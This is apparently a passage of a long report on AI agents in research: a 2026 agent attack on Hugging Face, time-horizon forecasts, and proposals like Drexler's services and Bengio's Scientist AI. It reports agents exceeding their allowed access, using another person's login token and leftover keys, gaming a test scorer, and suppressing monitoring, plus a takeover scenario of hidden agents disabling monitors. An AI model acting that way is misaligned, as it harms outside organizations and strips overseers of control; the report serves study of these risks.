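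| Anthropic's tests, from April | Hacking exercises | Agents breached three real organizations | A malicious package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic announced it | At least three months for the earliest |
| OpenAI training run, September 20 | Not public | An agent used an outside chatbot | None reported | Monitoring at OpenAI | About five days |

The disclosure times run from the incident, or the end of the attack, to the first public account, so they do not show how long a company knew about an incident before disclosing it. OpenAI announced its part in the July attack a day after finding the connection, but it had known about some of the May activity for more than two months before describing it publicly.

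There were probably many more cases. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. The California complaint says OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. It also mentions incidents involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation. No court has tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean it attacked anyone.

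### Partway to a takeover, or bad security

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was much more alarmed after the investigation. Six months earlier, the typical documented case of cheating involved one agent that changed a test or peeked at an answer. She felt that the July attack, compared with those cases, was more than halfway to a full takeover by AI. This was her own view, not METR's.

Cotra imagines agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company and then disabling the systems meant to find it. The company keeps building more capable models and giving them more of its work, while the hidden agents recruit those models. Once governments and armies also depend on the models, the agents could take power. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, but she did not mean that a takeover would follow that soon.

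Some of the July events support Cotra's view. Agents that were running out of time passed their work to successors, so the project outlasted individual agents. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. But activity on the board dropped sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, so the group still depended on OpenAI to keep its members running. The agents' goal was also to pass a test, and a hidden operation lasting months would require a goal that continued after the test ended. Cotra's "halfway" is therefore an impression of how much behavior had changed and doesn't measure how much change remains.

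The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the same events to negligence. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance.

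There is strong evidence that security was poor, since OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. But better security would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. They would still have spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, only with less success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later understood that models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise argues that people who treat the incident as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

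The two readings lead to different advice. If the problem is security, companies can put their agents on computers with no outside connection. That might work for a hacking test, but the chemist's agent needs to read new papers and order laboratory tests, so she would lose part of what she wanted it for. If the problem is what agents learn to pursue, companies also have to change how they train agents, which nobody has yet shown they can do reliably.

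Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, remains unworried about extinction and in November put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Being the victim of an attack doesn't make him an expert on that question, and his company benefits when people feel comfortable with open AI models. Exame points out that the attack provides no rate for calculating such a risk.

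### Pauses, a shelved release and a lawsuit

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on July 20, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic halted hacking tests that involved outside systems and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

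The September 20 incident came about three weeks after OpenAI started that large run. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

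In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to California's complaint as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About a month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Disabling monitoring is the second step in Cotra's sequence, although being able to do it is not evidence of a plan to stay hidden.

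California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state is asking a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make the company give up any profits from the practices the state objects to. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

### The runs that nobody reports

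No one can calculate from these incidents how often autonomous agents do something harmful, because companies do not report how many runs go well. The 80 alleged cases at OpenAI would be one in every 12,500 runs if there were a million runs, but one in every 1.25 million if there were 100 million. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, which would help explain their causes. To estimate a rate, companies would also have to count the runs without incidents.

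Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the message board, which is 6% if there were 20,000 agents and 1.5% if there were 80,000. But these agents influenced one another. Nearly all of those established on the board joined the July attack once it was under way, and most might not have done anything similar if they had never found the board. The chemist therefore can't use the percentage to predict what a single agent working alone would do.

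Most of the serious incidents also happened during hacking tests, which measured how well agents could break into systems. As in AISI's tests, the agents may have been less careful about limits than they would be when searching for a drug.

The incidents in May are more relevant to ordinary research, even though they did no known harm. One agent needed a file from a protein database that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the shared service asking for it. A day later, an agent that needed the same file was allowed to use the internet but could not find the file there. It then tried to get the file from Hugging Face with somebody else's login token.

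## Whether the step from tool to autonomous system is short or long

In July 2026, agents organized an attack on Hugging Face over several days, yet the agents in the NeurIPS test could not produce an acceptable paper in six days. People who disagree about how far today's tools are from autonomous systems can each find support in such results, because they often mean different things by that distance. They may mean the engineering work needed to let a model carry out what it proposes. They may also mean reliability, which is how much the model can do before a mistake ruins the result, or independence, which is how far people can leave it to direct the work.

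The chemist could do the engineering work in an afternoon by giving her chatbot a search engine, a computer and an account with a testing laboratory. But the chatbot would not be reliable enough if it confused two batches of cells in the third week. Even if it carried out every task correctly, it might still need her to decide what to try after all the compounds had failed.

### Letting a model act

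Branwen recalls that within a few weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. A command line controls a computer through typed commands, so a very simple scaffold was enough to connect GPT-3 to one.

GPT-3 did not become a useful agent as a result. Three years later AutoGPT, a program that ran the much stronger GPT-4 in a loop, got a great deal of attention but tended to repeat steps without making progress on complicated tasks. So a model can start acting long before it can complete much of what it attempts. Such a model can still be unsafe, because a single command can delete the wrong files.

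Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might propose this step itself. Suppose the chemist asks for the best plan for finding her drug with the resources she has. Those resources include the AI, which may be better at the work than anything else she could use. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be something like "turn me into an agent with that goal". The plan might not say this openly. It might only have her consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would have much the same effect.

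The objection that a system able to plan its own promotion is already an agent seems right about only part of the argument. A tool could recommend automation simply because it was good advice. That would require information that an agent could do the job faster, but not a preference about whether the chemist agreed. Armstrong also suggests that a tool with certain preferences might mislead her about the purpose of its plan. The objection is right about this case, because a system that chose its words to bring about an outcome would be acting through its display, which Karnofsky's definition of a tool rules out.

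One reader replied to Armstrong that a tool told to do a limited task "and stop" would not create an agent to continue the work, since that would disobey the instruction. The answer in the same discussion was that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts what the tool does but not what its plan contains. Another reader asked how to keep people from gradually making a tool more like an agent, when each addition seems like a good idea at the time.

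Companies gave language models web search, then the ability to run code and control other software, because these additions made the models more useful. No model had to suggest them. By January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was predicting that agents might "join the workforce" that year, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes. Eric Drexler expects specialized AI services to come before general agents, but no engineering constraint requires that order.

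### What the scaffold contributes

The same model can look like a poor agent or an excellent one, depending on its scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the rules and work out what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with members of the public who tried the same games.

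GPT-6 Astra's best score with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, was 62.7%. Its best score was 99.9% with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories. The higher score cost about $19,000 and the lower about $26,000. The two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but changing the harness also raised the score when the setting stayed the same, from 62.7% to 98.6% at the maximum setting and from 17.5% to 98.0% at the low setting.

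OpenAI had found the reason in July, while investigating why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth of what it had been.

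This is compatible with Adamczewski's finding that a memory, a to-do list and helpers did not improve results on the sequence conjectures. Adamczewski added them to a scaffold that already worked, whereas OpenAI restored a memory that it trains its models to rely on. The comparison suggests that a poor scaffold can hide a great deal of ability, and that additions to an adequate scaffold may do little. It also means that a user could make a released model much more capable by changing a few settings after its developers had finished their safety tests.

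The harness explains only part of Astra's improvement over Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the better model added about 55 points and the better harness another 37.

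Astra can also build some of its own software tools. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game with guards. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to break out of its sandbox.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, like the part of the chemist's work in which a quick test gives a clear answer. Performance on them is much weaker evidence of whether an agent could realize that the chemist was testing the wrong kind of cell.

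### Long tasks and small mistakes

The chance of an ordinary mistake grows with the number of steps, just as the chance of a harmful action does. If a single mistake ruins the project, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 100-step project about 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would finish about 90% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which a short test might not detect, can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

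Agents can also correct mistakes, but only those they find out about. A programming agent may find out within seconds because the program crashes, while a contaminated dish of cells might look healthy for weeks.

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the best-known measure of how far agents can get, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates its success to the human working time:

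chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and b at 1, for example, a model would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 29% of 40-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. But a chemist deciding whether to leave an agent alone with irreplaceable samples might care more about that horizon than the 50% one.

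METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can run unattended. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them. A long task in METR's sense is work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

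A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So many tasks don't fit the simple picture of independent steps that each carry the same small risk of failure. Some contain something the model can't do, so running it again won't help.

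### From minutes to a working week

METR measured a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that spring. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's revised data, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and other estimates made during 2026 were near four months.

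METR calls values above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable, because it had too few long tasks and knew too little about them. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human working times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The upper end of its uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

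*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the tasks themselves. At the time, only 14 of them fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models, so getting one or two more right could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Many were security exercises and machine-learning problems, which AI companies deliberately train their models on. The post argues that progress on these kinds of work may not carry over to others, though it doesn't accuse companies of training for the chart.

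METR has since replaced the old starting point. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

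The table shows how long it would take to reach a working month (167 hours) or a working year (about 2,000 hours) if the doubling continued at different speeds. Both figures are based on a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a month's work | From a week's work to a month's | From a week's work to a year's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 8 months | 23 months |
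| 7 months | 24 months | 14 months | 40 months |

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's release in September 2026, tasks as long as a working year would come within reach around May 2028. If the doubling time returned to seven months, that would happen at about the end of 2029. The doubling time affects these dates much more than whether the horizon today is 30 hours or 50, because that difference is less than one doubling.

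*METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January revision, put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. But it expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budget. Once it became a large part, it could grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The November figure shows no sign of slowing yet, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

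### Benchmark tasks and real work

Agents do worse in ordinary work than these horizons suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at about 87% of six-hour tasks if it followed the curve above, again with b at 1. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour assignments without human help, up from 13% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For two-to-four-hour assignments, the rate rose from 23% to 46%.

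Several differences help explain the gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and it times people who are new to the project. An assignment at OpenAI may be badly described, or may depend on past conversations or on code that only a few people understand. METR also mostly uses automatic scoring, while a researcher can reject a program that passes all its tests if nobody could maintain it. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result.

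In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is large enough to discredit the short forecasts. He used the companies' data to estimate the length of tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time, and got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times as long. The difference between a newcomer and an expert who already knows the project might account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave a factor of three or four for everything else.

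A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If AI improved as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, its performance on real work would be only about 18 months behind, which would lengthen a short forecast slightly. Naam's claim that AI improves more slowly at real work is therefore more important. He finds that OpenAI's 80% length grew much less between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

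Five months is a short period, and researchers don't assign the same tasks each month. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers might also learn which tasks agents do well and assign more of those, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI has warned that changes in what people delegate may explain part of its improvement. Naam adjusts for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools, but the available data can't show whether October's tasks were as hard as June's.

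Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write software for running finished models. Even work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If the chemist needs five hours to check an analysis that would take her six hours to do herself, she saves one hour when it is right and may lose five when it is wrong.

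### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. The percentage doesn't mean that Claude could complete 26% of Anthropic's projects. If a project had five tasks, and Claude had an independent 26% chance of leading each, it would lead all five in about one project in 840.

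In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. OpenAI's claim is therefore about reliability on assigned work, and the system has much less independence than the name "intern" might suggest.

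Both companies measured their own systems, which they also sell. In the autumn, staff from METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though they were very uncertain about that figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

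Most of that help was not autonomous. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. A company can therefore double its pace while people still direct the work, which weakens the claim that faster research requires giving up control.

In informal polls, employees thought the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but the figure could be consistent with a company-wide speedup of about two. By Amdahl's law, the company as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast if AI made half of its work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest.

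The estimate of 1.9 has weaknesses. It rests on tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

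OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), considers where the ideas behind its models came from. The researchers responsible for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

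Those are small steps toward what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem, and the evidence for them is a few people's memories of who had which idea. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review.

Models also showed weak judgment in METR's November tests. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is a fairly good stand-in for choosing a research project, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and notice how the measurement could mislead. But these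 staff design evaluations for a living, so an AI could fail to impress them and still be as good as a beginner.

### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the distances to shrink quickly because AI will speed up the research that improves AI. In its original *AI 2027* scenario from 2025, AI completes software tasks by late 2026 that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it completes tasks that take them more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. The measured horizon of about a week is well short of that scenario, even before allowing for the messiness of real work.

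The feedback could still change the later dates considerably. Six doublings at four months each take two years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, all six would take about 19 months. If each took 10% more, because the easy improvements ran out, they would take about 31. The first pattern can't continue indefinitely, since it would produce unlimited doublings within 40 months. Forecasters who use it are claiming that the limits are far away.

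Zvi accepts something close to this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's Anthropic report puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, possibly less than a year away. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic had removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version. The extrapolation also goes from AI used mostly as an assistant to AI that works without people, and a twofold speedup does not show how quickly the remaining human work will disappear.

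OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Announcing this target may help the company raise money and recruit staff, so it is weaker evidence than an independent forecast. The system OpenAI describes works under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet the target without achieving the kind of independence Zvi has in mind.

Some researchers who expected fast progress have still underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative a month later. In 2023, Christiano saw no compelling reason why an AI that succeeds at long tasks must have dangerous wants. But in *AI #195*, Zvi reports that Christiano went on a podcast in November 2026 to warn that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, though Zvi adds that they might not.

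In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and people with strong forecasting records and got much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters.

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 exists because the two dates answer different questions. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI that could run most of a machine-learning laboratory would still fail if it were a mediocre judge or psychotherapist. The survey also predates GPT-6 Astra, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

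Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system needs to learn how the physical world works, largely from sensory data, before it can plan well. Astra's results on the puzzle games are some evidence against this, since it built working models of unfamiliar games and needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. But those games were small worlds with exact rules, so biology, where data is missing and measurements are unreliable, would be a much better test of his claim.

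Naam's claim is easier to check in the near term. If the length of the work that OpenAI's researchers delegate followed METR's latest trend, it would grow from his figure of 16 minutes to about four hours by the end of 2027. If it is still under an hour by then, the benchmarks will have been a poor guide to when the chemist can leave her agent alone for an afternoon.

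## Designs that seek discoveries with less autonomy

The chemist might not want to leave her agent alone for an afternoon, even if it could work that long without a mistake. She wants a drug, and a design that found one while choosing fewer of its own steps would suit her better. Researchers have proposed several such designs. We can judge from a proposal whether a design is coherent and where it would probably fail, but we need a working system to tell whether it finds drugs.

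### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services in place of one mind that can do everything. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources. For the chemist, one service might use an hour of computing time to read papers and return a ranked list of proteins. Another would design molecules for whichever protein she picked, and a third would estimate how toxic they are. Each service would stop after delivering its result, and none would have the overall task of finding a drug.

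Drexler calls the collection Comprehensive AI Services. The collection as a whole has general ability because some of its services build new ones. If the chemist needs to know whether a compound can get through the mucus in the lungs, and no service predicts that, a development service can train one that does. Drexler argues that such a collection could eventually perform at a superhuman level on almost any task, and could improve AI without any program rewriting its own code. The collection would produce agents among other things, but progress would not depend on them.

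The safety argument relies on the limits. If training rewards a service only for producing a good list within the hour, acquiring money or a backup copy for use next month wouldn't increase its reward. Services can also check each other's work. For example, one might propose a molecule while another, trained differently, looks for faults in it. Drexler thinks people can easily prevent such systems from colluding if the systems differ enough and can't remember their earlier dealings. He doesn't claim that the whole arrangement is safe, and he warns that services could help people build dangerous agents.

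Richard Ngo discussed the idea with Drexler several times and remained skeptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he accepts that AI services will probably be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AI. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

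Combining AI services is hard because many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand an idea and pass it to another that wrote essays. People could specify what each service does and how it passes on its results, but Ngo expects systems that learn for themselves how to divide the work internally to do better. If many services need the same abilities, it would also be cheaper to build one system that has them all.

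Someone also has to choose which services to use and in what order. If the chemist does this, her judgment limits the project. If an overseer service does it, that service needs broad knowledge and has to plan far ahead, and it can use all the others to pursue whatever goal it has. Ngo expects companies to hand over this role for efficiency, because a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice only adds delay. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

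The discoveries described earlier partly support each of them. Insilico found its lung drug with separate programs that people connected, much as Drexler proposes. But in Adamczewski's test on number sequences, a model with simple tools did much better than a system whose developers had laid out the search procedure. That fits Ngo's expectation, although the model was also newer.

### Drexler's review in 2023

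Drexler revisited his report four years later, after the rise of language models. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single kind of general model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thought his abstract picture still held, because people were using these models in focused roles.

He had argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, but he now thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened that argument. General agents seemed easier to build than before, and he thought companies would probably develop them. He also found it worrying that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could imitate a dangerous one. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable group of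 systems with focused tasks.

The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Drexler's view. Each agent had a bounded task, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, yet they organized themselves. However, the system didn't meet most of Drexler's conditions, because most of the activity came from one persistent model and the message board served as a shared memory. The attack is therefore good evidence that giving an agent a bounded task doesn't confine its behavior to that task, but weaker evidence about services that use different models, retain no memory and can't communicate with each other.

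### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, wants a single, highly intelligent system without goals. The Scientist AI that he and colleagues proposed in 2025 combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

Suppose a compound reduces scarring in a dish of lung cells. It may be blocking the protein the chemist chose, or it may be making the cells too sick to produce scar tissue. The world model weighs each theory by multiplying the probability of the observed data under that theory by a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to describe the theory. If the poison theory takes two more bits to describe than the protein theory, it starts with a quarter of the weight. If the results so far are four times as likely under the poison theory,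 the two end up with equal weight.

The world model keeps both theories. This is meant to prevent overconfidence from settling on one explanation too early. The agents in the NeurIPS test made that mistake when they dropped their first ideas after small experiments.

The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Suppose the compound has a 40% chance of helping patients if the protein theory is right and a 2% chance if the poison theory is. If the two theories have equal weight, the machine should return 21%. It doesn't recommend whether to run a trial. Nobody can calculate this probability exactly when there are countless theories, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly from artificial examples generated using the world model.

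An ordinary language model also produces probabilities, but they are probabilities of words and depend on what people tend to write. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by relabeling the training data. If a company's press release says its compound cures mice, the data record that the company made this claim on a certain date. The claim itself becomes a separate statement with an unknown truth value, which the system has to estimate. Measurements and proofs can enter the data as facts. The system is meant to learn to explain why people say things without learning to say them itself.

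A second learned component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might help with a question. For the lung drug, these could be that the compound reaches the lungs, that it blocks the protein there, and that the protein causes scarring in patients. If the chances are 80%, 70% and 50%, each assuming that the previous statements are true, there is a 28% chance that all three are true. The chemist can read the statements and see that the one about patients is the least certain.

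### Choosing the experiment that separates two theories

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that probabilities like these can be used to design experiments, and that science therefore does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. A standard method is to choose the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories the most.

For an experiment with two possible results, the uncertainty about a result that has probability p is

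H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty H is one bit when p is 50% and zero when the result is certain. The expected information is H for the overall prediction minus the average H for the separate theories' predictions. The chemist starts with one bit of uncertainty because her two theories are equally likely.

| Experiment | Result to look for | Chance if the compound blocks the protein | Chance if it poisons the cells | Expected information |
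|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test on another patient's cells | Scarring falls | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Count the healthy cells after a week | Most are healthy | 90% | 20% | 0.40 bits |
| Remove the protein from the cells, then add the compound | Scarring falls anyway | 5% | 95% | 0.71 bits |

Removing the protein is the best experiment. If scarring still falls without the protein, the chance that the compound is a poison rises from 50% to 95%. Repeating the test on another patient's cells has an equally uncertain result, but both theories predict the same thing, so it cannot help the chemist choose between them.

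The most informative experiment may not be the best one to do next. If removing the protein takes three weeks and counting cells takes one, counting gives more information per week. The ranking also covers only the theories on the list. If the compound appears to work because somebody mislabeled the dishes, neither theory is right, and calculating with these numbers would not reveal the mistake. The world model would have to generate that explanation, which is part of what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem.

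A rule that ranks experiments only by how much information they would yield can also recommend dangerous ones. For example, giving the compound to 200 patients tomorrow would reveal more about whether it helps people than any test on cells in a dish. Someone has to exclude such experiments on other grounds, even if the predictor has no goal of harming anyone.

### Keeping hidden goals out

Suppose a funder asks the system whether the chemist's project will succeed. If the system answers that it will probably fail, the funder may withdraw, and the project will then fail. A system rewarded in training for forecasts that came true after people heard them could therefore learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts, influencing the world without anyone having asked it to.

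Bengio and colleagues propose to prevent this by isolating training from the world. The system trains on a fixed dataset, and no version of it is selected because of what happened after people used its answers. A later version can train on new observations, but only as records to explain. The 2026 paper calls this property consequence invariance.

Another measure is asking counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the project if the system didn't exist or nobody saw its answer. This removes the influence but may make the answer less useful, because the funder intends to read it. In the 2026 version, the question is instead what would happen if the system released a particular answer. The project might have a 30% chance if the funder hears "30%" and an 80% chance if the funder hears "80%". Both forecasts would be accurate, so something has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues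 use ordinary code for this, with explicit rules that people can inspect.

The inference machine also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over many answers. This protection depends on the surrounding system, because a scaffold that feeds the machine its own past answers would give it a memory. Some agents in AISI's tests gained a memory in a similar way, from what earlier runs had left behind.

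### What the 2026 safety case proves

The same ordinary code, or scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a harm that people have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. A predictor is therefore dangerous if it underestimates harm often enough that the scaffold releases an answer that causes a disaster.

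Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces such a predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of randomly initialized predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training loss, which measures their error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

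The proof takes a few lines, and the difficult part is showing that both numbers are small. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards the consequences of an answer, so it would favor dangerous predictors only by accident. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. The paper's example is a mental health chatbot, where harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments about each. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

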